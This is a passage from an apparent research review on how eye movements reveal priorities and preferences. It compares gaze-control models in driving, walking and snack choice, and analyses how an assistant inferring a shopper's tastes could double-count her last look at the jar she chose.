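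Similar evidence comes from tasks done by hand. *Models of gaze control for manipulation tasks* (2013) compared the timing of hand and eye movements in a robot simulation with human data, and only the models that included both uncertainty and reward matched the human data.

### Stepping on blurred targets

Whereas the drivers' uncertainty came from a fault in a virtual car, the walkers in *Adaptive Gaze Strategies to Reduce Environmental Uncertainty During a Sequential Visuomotor Behaviour* (Domínguez-Zamora, Gunn and Marigold, 2018) faced uncertainty from targets on a real floor. Twelve people walked across a dim laboratory and stepped on three projected patches of light. The more blurred a patch was, the harder it was to locate its centre. In one condition people had to put the middle of the foot on the centre as accurately as possible, and in the other they only had to step somewhere in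 the patch.

When accuracy mattered and all three patches in a walk were equally blurred, people spent 41.6 per cent more of the walk looking at the patches when they were most blurred than when they were sharpest. When accuracy didn't matter, the difference was 19.3 per cent. So uncertainty still had some effect on gaze in the less demanding task, unlike in the driving study. People still had to hit the patch, so they had a reason to find out roughly where it was. The sharpest patches were the brightest, so brightness can't explain why people looked longer at blurred ones.

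The extra looking seems to have helped, since longer gaze at the first and third patches went with smaller errors in foot placement. For the same gaze time on the first patch, the error was about 25 millimetres larger when the patch was very blurred than when it was sharp. The researchers did not control how long people looked, so part of the association between gaze time and error may have another cause.

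People did not look long enough to make up fully for the blur, and their steps on very blurred patches remained less accurate. They could have gained time by walking more slowly, but blur did not change their speed. Domínguez-Zamora and colleagues suggest that people were avoiding the extra energy that a change of pace requires. A learner that did not account for this energy use would underestimate how much they cared about accuracy.

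People also looked longest at the first patch when accuracy was important, and they usually looked at the patches in order. In the less demanding task, with equally blurred patches, their eyes left a patch about 270 milliseconds before the foot landed on it. A learner that matched each look with the foot's movement at that moment would often assign the look to the wrong step.

### The goal and the way to it

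To navigate, people need to remember where they are going and work out how to get there. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, Zhu, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) asked people in virtual reality to find a banana in an arena and travel to it with a joystick. The banana vanished 200 milliseconds after they looked at it, so they had to remember its location. The five arenas ranged from an open space to a maze in which most places were connected by only one route, and people could see over all the barriers. They took efficient routes, about 1.1 times the shortest possible length on rewarded trials.

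People looked near the place where the banana had been for 66 per cent of the time before they set off and 54 per cent of the time while they were moving, even though there was no longer anything to see there. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fixating the place may help people remember it.

To test whether the other looks were useful, the researchers calculated the relevance of every passage between neighbouring parts of the arena:

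relevance_k = [V(start | k open) − V(start | k blocked)]²

V is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal. If the route is 10 metres with a passage open and 16 metres with it blocked, the passage has a relevance of 36. A passage in a distant corner has a relevance of zero if the route is 10 metres either way. The measure assumes that people are equally unsure about every passage, so it reflects how much a mistake would matter but not differences in what people know.

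People looked at relevant passages more than would be expected by chance. The chance scores came from scoring the same looks against a randomly chosen goal. A randomly chosen real score exceeded a randomly chosen chance score 77 per cent of the time before people moved and 68 per cent while they were moving. As the arenas became more complex, people looked less at the goal and more at relevant passages elsewhere. In the simplest arena, where they could usually travel in a straight line, looks away from the goal were no more relevant than chance.

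A learner using the value model would do fairly well in the open arena, since people looked mostly at the place they wanted to reach. In the maze it would assign more and more of the reward to gaps between barriers, which people wanted only to pass through. The order of the looks could help it avoid this mistake. People's eyes sometimes swept along the route they were about to take. These sweeps more often ran backwards from the goal before people set off, and forwards once they were moving. A gap in the middle of a sweep is probably a step on the way to something else. Crowds may complicate the pattern, because in *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* people crossing a crowded space alternated rapidly between looks that served their overall goal and looks at changing obstacles.

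### What a glance at the speedometer reveals

In all these tasks, a look is evidence that a subtask matters to the person and that she is too uncertain about its current state. Frequent looks at a speedometer therefore don't show that a driver wants to go fast. She may be trying to stay below a limit in a car with an erratic accelerator. In the quadratic example, the value of a look was w × s², which does not depend on her preferred speed g. Her looks can help a learner estimate how much she minds being at the wrong speed, but the learner also has to observe her driving to infer which speed she wants.

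Gaze can be the better source for priorities. Changing the instructions in the driving study altered average speed by only 0.36 kilometres an hour, while the speedometer's share of looking rose from 11 to 29 per cent. A learner that saw only the driving would have found it hard to tell which task came first. (Leaving out the drivers who rarely checked the speedometer may have made the driving look more uniform than it was.)

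To infer a driver's priorities from how often she looks at something, the learner must also know how quickly her uncertainty grows. In the simplified threshold model, a driver with a threshold of 1 and a noise rate of 0.5 looks at the speedometer every two seconds, as does a driver with a threshold of 2 and a noise rate of 1. The second driver cares less about her speed and has a less predictable car. Johnson and colleagues point out that their selection rule can be inverted to find the priorities and noise levels that best explain a gaze recording, but they had not yet done this.

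Actions can supply some of the missing information. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) divided a virtual walk into the tasks of following a path, avoiding obstacles and collecting targets. They then used modular IRL to estimate each task's reward from the movements of 25 people. Each object contributes r × γ^d to the value of an action, where r is the task's reward, d is the distance to the object after the action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, also estimated for each task. A learner that had these estimates could use gaze mainly to work out what the person was unsure about.

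The learner would still need a list of the tasks. In these experiments, the researchers chose two or three tasks and set their importance through instructions, without measuring how much people cared about them. Most of the settings were virtual, so a collision did no harm. A driver on a real road might be watching a cyclist, looking for a turning and worrying about a child in the back seat. If the learner's list contained only speed and following distance, it would have to attribute a glance in the mirror at the child to one of those or treat it as noise.

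## Models of optimal sampling fitted to fixations in food choice

A choice between two snacks avoids most of the difficulties of studying gaze during driving. The person has one task, the researcher knows all the options, and each relevant fixation lands on one of them. People can also rate each snack in advance, so the researcher can test whether a model predicts from those ratings where they look. A reward learner has to do the reverse and infer preferences from gaze. Some of the most detailed models of gaze and preference come from such experiments.

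### Rating snacks and choosing between them

*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) introduced the task that these models use. Hungry participants saw 70 snack foods one at a time and rated how much they would like to eat each one, from −10 to 10. They then made up to 100 choices between two snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second. The experimenters left out snacks with negative ratings and only paired snacks whose ratings differed by at most five points.

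The data cover 39 people, who looked at the snacks for a median of about 1.4 seconds per choice. A later experiment used the same procedure with three snacks at a time. In both experiments, people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last, even when the snacks had equal ratings.

### Evidence that depends on where the eyes are

To explain this pattern, Krajbich and colleagues proposed the attentional drift-diffusion model. The person keeps a running total x of the evidence for the left snack over the right one. It starts at zero and changes every millisecond. While she looks at the left snack,

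x_t = x_(t−1) + d(r_left − θ r_right) + noise

and while she looks at the right snack,

x_t = x_(t−1) + d(θ r_left − r_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are her ratings, d sets how fast evidence builds up, and θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack she is not looking at. She chooses the left snack if x reaches 1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. The original fit gave d = 0.0002 and θ = 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each millisecond.

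Suppose she rates the left snack 6 and the right snack 4. While she looks left, x rises by an average of 0.96 a second. While she looks right, it falls by an average of 0.44 a second, even though she prefers the left snack. If she divides her time equally, x drifts towards the left snack at 0.26 a second. The noise over one second has a standard deviation of 0.63, so she will sometimes choose the right snack, and more often if she happens to look at it longer.

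The model does not explain why she looks where she does, so it gives a reward learner no theory of how preferences produce looks. To simulate a choice, researchers draw the length of each look from the lengths in real recordings, and her gaze moves from one snack to the other regardless of the value of x. The draws can depend on the ratings but not on how the decision is going. A reward learner could still use the model to interpret a choice. Choosing the snack she had looked at less would be stronger evidence of a preference than choosing the one she had looked at more.

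### Looking until it costs too much

In the value-of-information model of Callaway and colleagues, a simulated person begins each trial with the same Gaussian belief about the value of every snack. Every 100 milliseconds, she either samples again or stops. Sampling gives her a noisy signal that changes the mean and precision of her belief about the snack she is looking at, but it also reduces her total reward. When she stops, she chooses the snack with the highest mean.

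Callaway and colleagues only approximate the best policy. In a related problem with simpler signals, where they could calculate the best policy exactly, the approximation earned at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward. They then use a softmax to add noise to the simulated person's steps.

The model has five parameters, most of which they express in standard deviations of the ratings. One standard deviation is about 2.6 rating points.

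The noise in one signal is 2.60, so a single signal carries little information. A full second of looking at a snack provides ten signals and reduces her uncertainty from 1 to 0.63. Each signal lowers her reward by 0.0037 and each switch lowers it by 0.0100, as much as 0.27 seconds of looking. Her choice of steps is noisy even at the fitted inverse temperature of 364, because the differences between steps are tiny. If one step is better than another by 0.0037, the amount for a single signal, she is only about four times as likely to take it.

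The fifth parameter, α, allows her expectations to be wrong. The mean of her prior is α times the average rating of the snacks, so α = 1 means she expects snacks as good as the ones she will see, and α = 0 means she expects them to be worth nothing. The fitted value was 0.58, so in the two-snack experiment, where the average rating was 3.5, she would expect about 2.0.

These numbers determine when she should stop looking. Suppose she has looked at each of two snacks for a second, and her estimates differ by 0.2, or about half a rating point. Another second on either one would improve her choice by 0.075 on average and subtract 0.037 from her payoff, or 0.047 if she has to switch snacks, so she should keep looking. If the estimates differed by 1, another second would improve her choice by only 0.0006, so she should choose immediately.

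Callaway and colleagues fitted a single set of parameters to the even-numbered trials of both experiments and used it to predict the odd-numbered ones. Any difference the model predicts between choices with two snacks and choices with three therefore comes from the number of snacks and the ratings people gave them.

### Which snack people look at next

When people moved their eyes to another snack, it was usually one they had looked at less. The model predicts this because their estimate of that snack's value is more uncertain. For example, if a person has looked at the first of two snacks for one second and has not looked at the second, and her estimates of their values are equal, another second on the first is worth 0.15 and a second on the second is worth 0.31. The difference is far greater than the penalty for switching.

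With two snacks, though, almost any model would produce this pattern, because the snack someone is looking at has usually been looked at longer, and her gaze can only move to the other one. With three snacks, her gaze can move to either of two others, and people still tended to look next at the one they had looked at less.

The model also predicts that people choosing among three snacks will look mainly at the two with the highest estimates, unless the third is much more uncertain. A look helps only if it changes the choice, and it is most likely to do so by lowering the leader's estimate below the runner-up's or raising the runner-up's above the leader's. People did spend more time looking at the snacks they had rated higher. At the start of a trial they looked at the lowest-rated snack about as often as chance would predict, but they soon looked at it less. This gradual change suggests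 that their gaze followed estimates that improved during the trial. If the snacks' true worth had attracted their gaze directly, they should have neglected the worst one from the beginning.

Two more detailed predictions also held. After looking at each of the three snacks once, people were more likely to return from the third to the first the more the first snack's rating exceeded the second's. After only two looks, they were more likely to go back to the first snack, leaving the third unseen, if they had rated the first one highly. A rule that sends gaze to unseen items would not predict this. However, Callaway and colleagues say the data cannot distinguish their prediction about the top two snacks from a softmax over estimated values, which is the value model applied to changing beliefs.

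In a choice between two snacks, which look has the higher value of information depends only on how uncertain the value of each snack is. Apart from the switching cost, the policy is therefore the same whichever snack is better, which limits what a reward learner can infer from the direction of gaze in such choices. People choosing between two snacks did spend slightly more time overall on the better one, but Callaway and colleagues think this is probably because the last look tends to be at the snack the person chooses. The first look is rarely the last of the trial, so its duration provides a test that largely avoids this effect. When choosing among three snacks, people looked longer at the first one if they had rated it highly, but there was little sign of this when they chose between two.

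Looks also became longer during a trial, except for the last, which the choice cuts short. In the model, this happens because each new signal changes the estimate less as signals accumulate. A typical signal moves the estimate by 0.36 at the start, but by only 0.15 after a second of looking at that snack. Looks were longer with two snacks than with three, which fits this explanation because each snack gets more of the signals when there are only two. But the lengthening is weak evidence that people sample optimally, because *Proactive Information Sampling in Value-Based Decision-Making* also predicts it, using a rule in which the chance of switching depends on the ratio of the two uncertainties. Under that rule, looks lengthen because the ratio changes less and less as a trial goes on.

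### Where the model fails

When someone choosing among three snacks moves her eyes, she is less likely to look next at whichever of the other two she has already looked at longer. The optimal sampling model predicts that this tendency weakens as the gap in looking time grows, because a snack that has had far more attention than another probably has a high estimated value. In the recordings, the tendency weakens much less. The attentional drift-diffusion model comes closer, but only because researchers draw its fixations from the recordings.

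The model also makes the tendency to choose the last snack looked at much too weak for two snacks, though it predicts it well for three. With two snacks, the tendency depends mainly on α, because looking at a snack raises its estimate only if the person started out expecting too little. Setting α to 0 makes the tendency strong enough for two snacks but far too strong for three, where people also look more at snacks they already estimate highly. No single value fits both cases, so the fitted value of 0.58 is a compromise.

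The model also mispredicts timing. For three snacks, its first two looks are too short, and its predicted times for difficult choices are much too long. It also predicts faster choices when all the snacks are good. Several other datasets show this pattern, but Callaway and colleagues did not find strong evidence of it in these two.

Finally, the model's simulated people too often choose after looking at only one of the two snacks, while real people tend to look at both at least once. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may dislike uncertainty for its own sake. If so, a shopper may glance at a second jar even when what she sees is unlikely to change her mind.

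### Seeing the other snack out of the corner of the eye

Jang and colleagues fitted their model to the same two-snack recordings. In their model, the simulated person also gets evidence about the snack she is not looking at, but this evidence is noisier. The total amount of information per second is fixed, and a share κ of it concerns the unattended snack. If the overall noise variance is v, the variance is v/(1 − κ) for the snack she is looking at and v/κ for the other. With κ = 0.5, it would make no difference where she looked. The fitted value of κ was 0.004, so she learns as much about a snack from looking at it for one second as from looking at the other one for about four minutes.

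In simulations that held the total information constant, simulated decision-makers earned the most when κ was 0.5. The narrow focus that fits human data therefore has no advantage in this task. Jang and colleagues suggest that it may help in other tasks, such as recognising objects.

They assumed that people start by expecting every snack to be worth zero. Suppose two snacks are both worth 5, and someone looks at the left one for a second and the right one for half a second. With the fitted parameter values, her estimates would average 2.0 for the left snack and 1.3 for the right. She would prefer the left one only because looking at it longer had raised her estimate further above zero. By the same reasoning, looking longer at a snack she dislikes should make her less likely to choose it, as earlier experiments with unappealing items had found.

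The explanation led to two further predictions. The link between looking and choosing should be stronger when both snacks are good, because their worth is further above zero. It should be weaker when the decision takes a long time, because the snacks then receive more equal attention. The human data showed both patterns. When Jang and colleagues included both factors in one analysis, the effect of the snacks' combined rating remained clear, but the effect of time was no longer significant.

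Their model also reproduces the finding that the first look is short, the second long and the third medium, without copying these lengths from recordings. They aimed for an exact solution that matched the general patterns, and they acknowledge that other models will probably fit the details better. For instance, as the difference between the snacks grew, decision time seemed to fall in a straight line in the recordings but followed a curve in the model.

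The two teams used the same two-snack data, but their fitted values are very different. In the table, worth is in rating points, and noise is the standard deviation of the evidence from one second of looking.

| Quantity | Callaway and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worth of a snack before looking | 2.0 | 0 |
| Initial uncertainty | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Noise in one second of looking | 2.2 | 5.2 |
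| Cost of one second of looking | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Cost of one switch | 0.026 | 0.0065 |
| Looking time that costs as much as a switch | 0.27 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the models were fitted. Callaway and colleagues also had to fit the three-snack data, and they allowed for noise in how people choose where to look, while Jang and colleagues searched two million parameter settings for the one that best matched a set of general patterns. But a learner would still have to decide which parameter values to use. With the lower switching cost, a long look at one jar would be stronger evidence that the shopper can still learn something from looking at it.

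### Preferring what is better known

Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, explain the link between looking and choosing without assuming that people expect too little. In their model, the mean of the prior is the person's own average rating. Looking at a snack moves her estimate towards its true worth, which may be higher or lower than that average, and always reduces her uncertainty. The utility of the snack is

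U = m − A × s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of her belief and A measures how much she dislikes uncertainty. She chooses when the difference between the two utilities reaches a boundary, which moves closer to zero as time passes.

Suppose A is 1 and two snacks are both worth exactly what she expects, so that looking at them does not change either mean on average. If she looks longer at the left snack, so that her uncertainty is 1.7 for the left and 2.0 for the right, the left snack's utility is 0.3 higher and she is more likely to choose it. If a snack is worse than she expected, a longer look lowers its mean, which reduces its utility, but also lowers her uncertainty, which raises it.

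Li and Ma compared models by a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Summed over the 39 people, their model beat the original attentional drift-diffusion model by 461 points (95 per cent interval 136 to 887) but lost by 253 points (110 to 394) to a version of that model with the same kind of moving boundary as theirs. The boundary may therefore account for much of the improvement over the original. Setting A to zero made their model score worse, which is some evidence that uncertainty matters in itself. Letting the mean and variance of the prior vary freely also made it score worse.

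The model makes the wrong prediction for snacks people dislike. In the model, looking longer at a disliked snack can make it more attractive by reducing uncertainty about it, but people in experiments become less likely to choose it. Li and Ma suggest replacing U with the probability that the snack is worth more than some threshold. This probability would rise with looking time for good snacks and fall for bad ones.

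The more important limitation for a reward learner is that this model does not predict where people look. It takes the recorded sequence of looks as input and calculates the probability of the choice and of the total looking time.

### Using the models to learn rewards

The difference matters because a learner needs the probability of the looks and the choice together. By the chain rule,

P(fixations, choice | R) = P(fixations | R) × P(choice | fixations, R)

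Li and Ma's model and the attentional drift-diffusion model supply the second factor, while the models of Callaway and colleagues and Jang and colleagues can supply both. Given the value of each snack and a few parameters, the latter two generate each fixation, its duration, the choice and its timing. The six rules set out earlier mostly leave one or more of these outputs to other assumptions, and the driving models require a list of tasks and priorities instead of preferences. The Callaway and Jang models therefore provide the most complete fixation likelihoods available for learning what someone prefers, though only the Callaway model has been practical for more than two options. However, Zylberberg and colleagues found in 2026 that both models fail tests of how gaze relates to choice.

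To use such a model, a learner would have to compare simulated decisions with recorded ones. Callaway and colleagues' approximate likelihood does this by sorting each decision by four summary statistics into one of 250 categories for two snacks, or 1,875 for three. Some real decisions fall into categories that contain no simulated decisions. Assigning these categories a probability of zero would rule out the true preferences because of one odd trial, so the method mixes in a small probability for every category.

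Callaway and colleagues used this likelihood only to choose parameters. They judged the model by whether its average curves resembled the human ones. A model can match those curves and still estimate one person's preferences poorly from a few fixations.

The models also leave out many influences on gaze. Their simulated people are equally likely to look at any snack first, but in the two-snack recordings people looked first at the left one in 74 per cent of trials. A learner that did not account for this viewing habit could mistakenly attribute it to the snacks. Callaway and colleagues say that adding salience and preferences for certain positions would improve the fit, and that a reluctance to return to places just viewed might explain why the model's early looks are too short.

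Memory serves only as a source of signals. A simulated person starts every trial with the same belief about every snack, although the real participants had rated each one earlier in the session and had probably eaten many of them before. This assumption is clearly wrong for the shopper, who knows her usual jam well and the new one hardly at all. If the assistant assumed she had the same prior for both, it would predict that she would study both labels equally.

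People may also differ in which model describes them best, as well as in their parameters. Callaway and colleagues based their main results on one set of parameters for everyone, though they also fitted each person separately. Li and Ma compared three models and estimated that the drift-diffusion model with a moving boundary best described about 54 per cent of people, the original 26 per cent and their own model 21 per cent. They caution that establishing such differences would take more work.

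All of these results concern a single choice between two or three snacks that the person had already said she would like. A shopper, by contrast, may compare price, sugar content and size, and may buy several things that have to go together. Callaway and colleagues name choices with several attributes as a priority for future work. For these choices, the model would need separate beliefs about each attribute, because a look at a price tag gives information about only one of them, and a rule for combining those beliefs.

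## Whether gaze shapes a choice or follows it

People tend to choose the snack they looked at longer and the one they looked at last. The attentional drift-diffusion model explains both tendencies as effects of looking on choice. If that is right, a long look can tip the shopper's choice even if it was long by accident. Causation might also run the other way, if her growing liking for a jar draws her eyes back to it. Or, as in the post-decision model, she may be looking at the jar because she has already chosen it.

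An assistant should treat the look differently in each case. If looking at a jar gives it more weight in her choice, her purchase partly reflects where she happened to look, so it is weaker evidence of her tastes. If she looks at a jar because she likes it, the look is evidence of her liking. If she has already chosen, the look adds nothing to what the purchase will show.

Gaze could both shape a choice and follow it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes a 2003 study in which Shimojo and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive. As people approached their answer, they became steadily more likely to be looking at the face they would choose, a pattern known as the gaze cascade. Shimojo and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like and come to like it more by looking. The cascade alone can't establish that this loop exists. Pleskac,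 Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, point out that if people answered by reaching for an item, their hands would show a cascade too, and nobody would conclude that reaching had created the preference.

### Experiments that control exposure

Experimenters can test whether looking affects choice by controlling how long people look at each option. In *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) showed hungry people two similarly rated snacks in alternation, one for 300 milliseconds at a time and the other for 900. After six alternations, people chose one to eat. They chose a snack 7.3 percentage points more often when it had the longer exposure, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). The difference was 11.2 points in a second experiment with other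 foods that people liked or felt neutral about, and 9.7 points for art posters. Longer exposure made people 7 points less likely to choose foods they disliked.

These figures compare long exposure with short exposure, so the shift from an even split is about half as large, or 4 to 6 points for the items people did not dislike. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the usual effect of such manipulations was 2 to 4 points. The attentional drift-diffusion model with its original parameters predicts a much larger shift. If someone rates two snacks 4 and spends three quarters of her looking time on the left one, the evidence drifts towards it at 0.28 a second on average, and she should choose it about 80 per cent of the time. When researchers fit the model to free viewing, they may therefore be attributing an association between looking and choice to the effect of looking when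 it has another cause.

Exposure might also change what people see rather than what they like. Pleskac and colleagues tested this with two fields of flickering dots, described as fish in two ponds. One group chose a pond to fish from and earned money for the catch, while another judged which pond had more fish on average. In the first study, with 61 people, a red dot flashed briefly on one side before the ponds appeared, and people knew they should ignore it. Moving the flash from one side to the other changed choices as much as adding 11 dots to a pond in the group fishing for money, and 8 dots in the group judging the number of fish. The ponds averaged between 110 and 150 dots.

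In the second study, with 63 people, the ponds appeared in turn in the centre of the screen. Increasing one pond's share of the time from 33 to 75 per cent had the same effect as 39 extra dots for people choosing and 33 for people judging. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that attention makes an option seem more valuable as well as more numerous. The difference between the groups was reliable in both studies, but 73 to 84 per cent of the effect also appeared when people were only judging quantity. The second study shows that exposure can affect choice even when the eyes don't move between options. In the experiment on faces, by contrast, preferences shifted by about 10 per cent when people were made to turn their eyes to one face more often, but not when they viewed it for longer without shifting their gaze.

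### Longer looks at good and poor items

Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, controlled both the order and the duration of viewing. In two studies, 30 and 31 people rated consumer goods and then chose between pairs of them. The two items alternated in the centre of a screen, one for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200, until the person chose or five seconds had passed.

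Longer exposure made people more likely to choose an item when both items were good, and less likely when both were poor (p < 0.001 in the first study and p = 0.016 in the second). Across all pairs, exposure length had no reliable effect (p = 0.63 and p = 0.087). The poor items were merely dull, unlike the disliked foods used by Armel and colleagues.

Bayesian updating explains the reversal if people have a realistic idea of how good the items are on average. Suppose someone expects an item to be worth 5, and her initial uncertainty equals the noise in one signal. On average, one signal moves her estimate halfway from 5 to the item's true worth, and three signals move it three quarters of the way. If two items are worth 8 each, her estimates average 6.5 after one signal and 7.25 after three, so she prefers the item she looked at longer. If both are worth 2, the averages are 3.5 and 2.75,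 so she prefers the item she looked at less.

In the second study, people also reported their confidence in each rating. Confidence had the same kind of effect as exposure. When both items were good, people favoured the one they were surer about, and this tendency weakened or reversed when both were poor (p < 0.001 for the interaction). A general dislike of uncertainty, as in Li and Ma's model, would favour the better-known item whether the items were good or poor. Overall, people slightly preferred items they were surer about, but Frömer and colleagues attribute this to people expecting slightly too little from the items.

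In free viewing, people tend to choose what they look at longer. Frömer and colleagues offer two possible reasons why this differs from controlled viewing. Earlier experiments usually left out items that people had rated badly, so people may have expected worse items than they got, as the optimal-sampling models assume. Alternatively, people who control their own gaze may look more at whatever they already think is best. The researchers say that deciding between these explanations will require comparing free and controlled viewing in the same task.

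Controlled exposure can therefore show that looking changes choices, but not how much of the association between gaze and choice in free viewing arises this way. It also removes the person's own reasons for looking, which are what the assistant wants to learn about. A shopper who chooses where to look can return to a label when she has a question about it, so she may learn more from a second of her own looking than from a second imposed by an experimenter. Showing one item at a time also prevents her from seeing the other in peripheral vision, which might make the effect of exposure larger than it would be at a shelf.

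### Two predictions that failed

Free viewing can still test the explanations if they predict different patterns. Zylberberg and colleagues derived two predictions from the attentional drift-diffusion model.

The model predicts that the last-fixation bias, the tendency to choose the item one looked at last, will be stronger when both items are good. This is because, in the original fit, the model takes 70 per cent off the value of the item a person is not looking at, which removes 7 points from an item rated 10 but only 1.4 from an item rated 2.

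The other prediction is that the time spent looking at the chosen snack minus the time spent looking at the other will be larger when a choice contradicts the person's ratings than when it agrees with them. If someone picks the snack she rated lower, the model implies that she probably spent a lot of time looking at it, since otherwise the evidence would usually have favoured the other one. She would not need that extra looking time to choose the snack she rated higher.

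Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed six food-choice studies, including the original one by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. In the four with usable public records of the last look, the last-fixation bias either did not change significantly with the snacks' combined value or weakened as that value rose. In all six, the difference in looking time was about the same for consistent and inconsistent choices (p > 0.13 in each dataset).

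A non-significant result does not prove there is no difference, but the studies agree, so an unlucky sample is a less plausible explanation. Noise in the ratings is harder to rule out. If a person's liking for a snack had changed since she rated it, a choice that looked inconsistent might have matched what she wanted when she chose. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a version of the attentional model in which each snack's value varied from trial to trial, and it did no better. They leave open whether people compare features such as saltiness and attend to different ones from one choice to the next.

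Callaway and colleagues' model fails the same tests. It predicts that the link between the last look and the choice grows strongly with combined value, and that the difference in looking time is larger for inconsistent choices. Jang and colleagues' model predicts that the last look's influence depends on combined value, and that people who respond after about 1.5 seconds tend to choose the snack they looked at less.

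These tests used pairs of snacks and did not re-examine Callaway and colleagues' predictions about which of three snacks people look at next. An assistant might still use optimal sampling to interpret the shopper's early looks, while being more skeptical of its account of how looks affect the purchase.

### Committing first and looking afterwards

In the post-decision model, evidence accumulates to a bound as in the attentional model, but gaze does not affect the accumulation. Accumulation begins 0.3 seconds after the snacks appear, and the evidence drifts at a rate of κ(r_left − r_right), where κ is a constant and r is a rating. The person privately commits to a choice when the evidence reaches a bound, and the delays before the eye movement and the key press both start then. On some trials the key press comes first, so the person's last look before the response may be at the snack she rejected.

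The variance of the evidence is 1 + γ(r_left + r_right), so when γ is positive, the variance is higher for better snacks. Noisier evidence reaches a bound sooner, so the model can reproduce the finding that people choose faster when both snacks are good. The attentional model explains this finding without an extra assumption.

Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the model to choices and response times, without using gaze. It then reproduced the last-fixation bias and the gaze cascade. Each simulated person's eyes jump to the chosen snack at once, but the jumps occur at different times before the key press, so the average rises gradually. The model also reproduces the failure of both predictions, because the movement of the eyes after commitment does not depend on the ratings. (The researchers did choose the average eye delay of 0.35 seconds to match the size of the observed effects. Other delays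 changed the size but not the pattern.)

If some eye movements finish only after the key press, people should look at the chosen snack even more just after responding than just before. The researchers compared the 200 milliseconds on either side of the response and found that people did (p < 10⁻⁷). In these tasks the rejected snack usually disappeared at the key press, and anticipating this may have given people another reason to look at the chosen one.

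The post-decision model can also explain gaze when people pick the item they like less. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* found that when people picked the item they liked, they were more likely to choose the last one they looked at if it was the better one, and when they picked the item they disliked, they were more likely to do so if it was the worse one. The paper proposes that attention strengthens whatever evidence fits the goal. In the post-decision model, people look at the item they have already selected, even if they selected it as the one they like less.

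But the post-decision model predicts too weak an association between total looking time and choice. It also fails to explain why, in trials with two or three looks, people were more likely to choose the first snack they saw if their first look at it was longer (p = 0.013 and p = 0.026), even after controlling for both snacks' ratings. The model predicts no such association in trials with more than one look, though the data also showed none in trials with four or five looks.

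Some of the association must therefore arise before commitment, either because looking affects the decision or because an emerging preference affects gaze. Studies of other kinds of choice also suggest that it begins early. In *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, gaze moved clearly towards the chosen gamble in the last third of the decision. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* found a gaze bias that developed from about halfway through. Unless those decisions were very short, an eye movement a third of a second after commitment would come too late to explain either finding.

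Adding a post-decision eye movement to the attentional model helped it explain the last look. The combined model still predicted a larger difference in looking time for inconsistent choices and too weak an association between the first look and the choice. None of the models that Zylberberg and colleagues tested explains all the data.

The closest thing to a published reply is the reviews that the journal eLife printed with the paper. One reviewer argued that the eye delay was too long to reflect only execution and probably included part of a decision. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledged that the delay was especially long, since in monkeys only about 100 milliseconds separate the neural sign of commitment from the eye movement. Another reviewer said that his group's new model of information search correctly predicted equal looking-time differences for consistent and inconsistent choices.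 Zylberberg and colleagues found that their own version of that model did not, but they conceded that modeling fixation durations more realistically might change this.

### Counting a choice twice

The last option someone looks at can predict their choice very well. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation*, Knopp, Auras and colleagues (2025) found this even in a task unrelated to liking. Nine people watched two walking figures and said which moved more naturally. Their gaze carried more information about their answers than about which figure showed real human movement, and the last figure they looked at was the best predictor of the answer for all nine.

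An assistant that already knows what the shopper bought can easily make too much of such a look. The probability of the purchase and the last look together is

P(choice, last look | R) = P(choice | R) × P(last look | choice, R)

If she looked at the jar because she had chosen it, the second factor is just P(last look | choice). It is the same for every reward function, so it cancels when the assistant applies Bayes' rule, and the look adds nothing. An assistant that treats the look as separate evidence instead uses

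P(choice | R) × P(last look | R)

The start of this report assumed that actions and fixations are independent. That assumption is wrong here because gaze depends on the choice.

Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to jar A being worth one unit more to the shopper and jar B being worth one unit more, and that she picks the better jar 73 per cent of the time. After choosing, she looks last at the chosen jar with probability 0.8. If A is better, the probability that her last look is at A is

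0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.64

If jar B is better, the probability that she looks last at jar A is 0.36. When she buys A after looking at it last, the correct probability that A is better is 0.73. If the assistant treats the look as separate evidence, it raises this to 0.83. After three such purchases, it would be 99 per cent sure when it should be 95 per cent sure. If she always looked last at the jar she had chosen, the look would add no information beyond the purchase, and the assistant would count every purchase twice. If she looked last at B before buying A, the assistant would lower the probability to 0.61, when it should stay at 0.73.

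Looks from before she committed can still carry information of their own. The assistant could therefore separate them from later ones:

P(early looks, choice, late looks | R) = P(early looks | R) × P(choice | early looks, R) × P(late looks | choice)

The last factor does not depend on the reward function, so the assistant can ignore that factor once it has observed the choice. The middle factor allows for early looks influencing what she bought.

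It is hard to decide where early looks end. When Zylberberg and colleagues plotted gaze from the start of each trial, they left out the last 500 milliseconds before the response. In the original snack data, removing half a second would discard more than a third of the typical gaze record, and some of the discarded gaze may come from before the decision.

The assistant could instead give each look a probability q that it came after she had committed to a choice. For a look at the jar she bought, the likelihood would be q + (1 − q) × P(look | R, not yet committed). Suppose that before she commits, such a look has a probability of 0.7 if A is better and 0.3 if B is better. With q = 0, the look multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.3. With q = 0.6, it multiplies them by only 1.2. To set q for a shop, a researcher would have to measure how long people take to reach for a jar after deciding,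 which may be longer than they take to press a key.

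## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to eye movements

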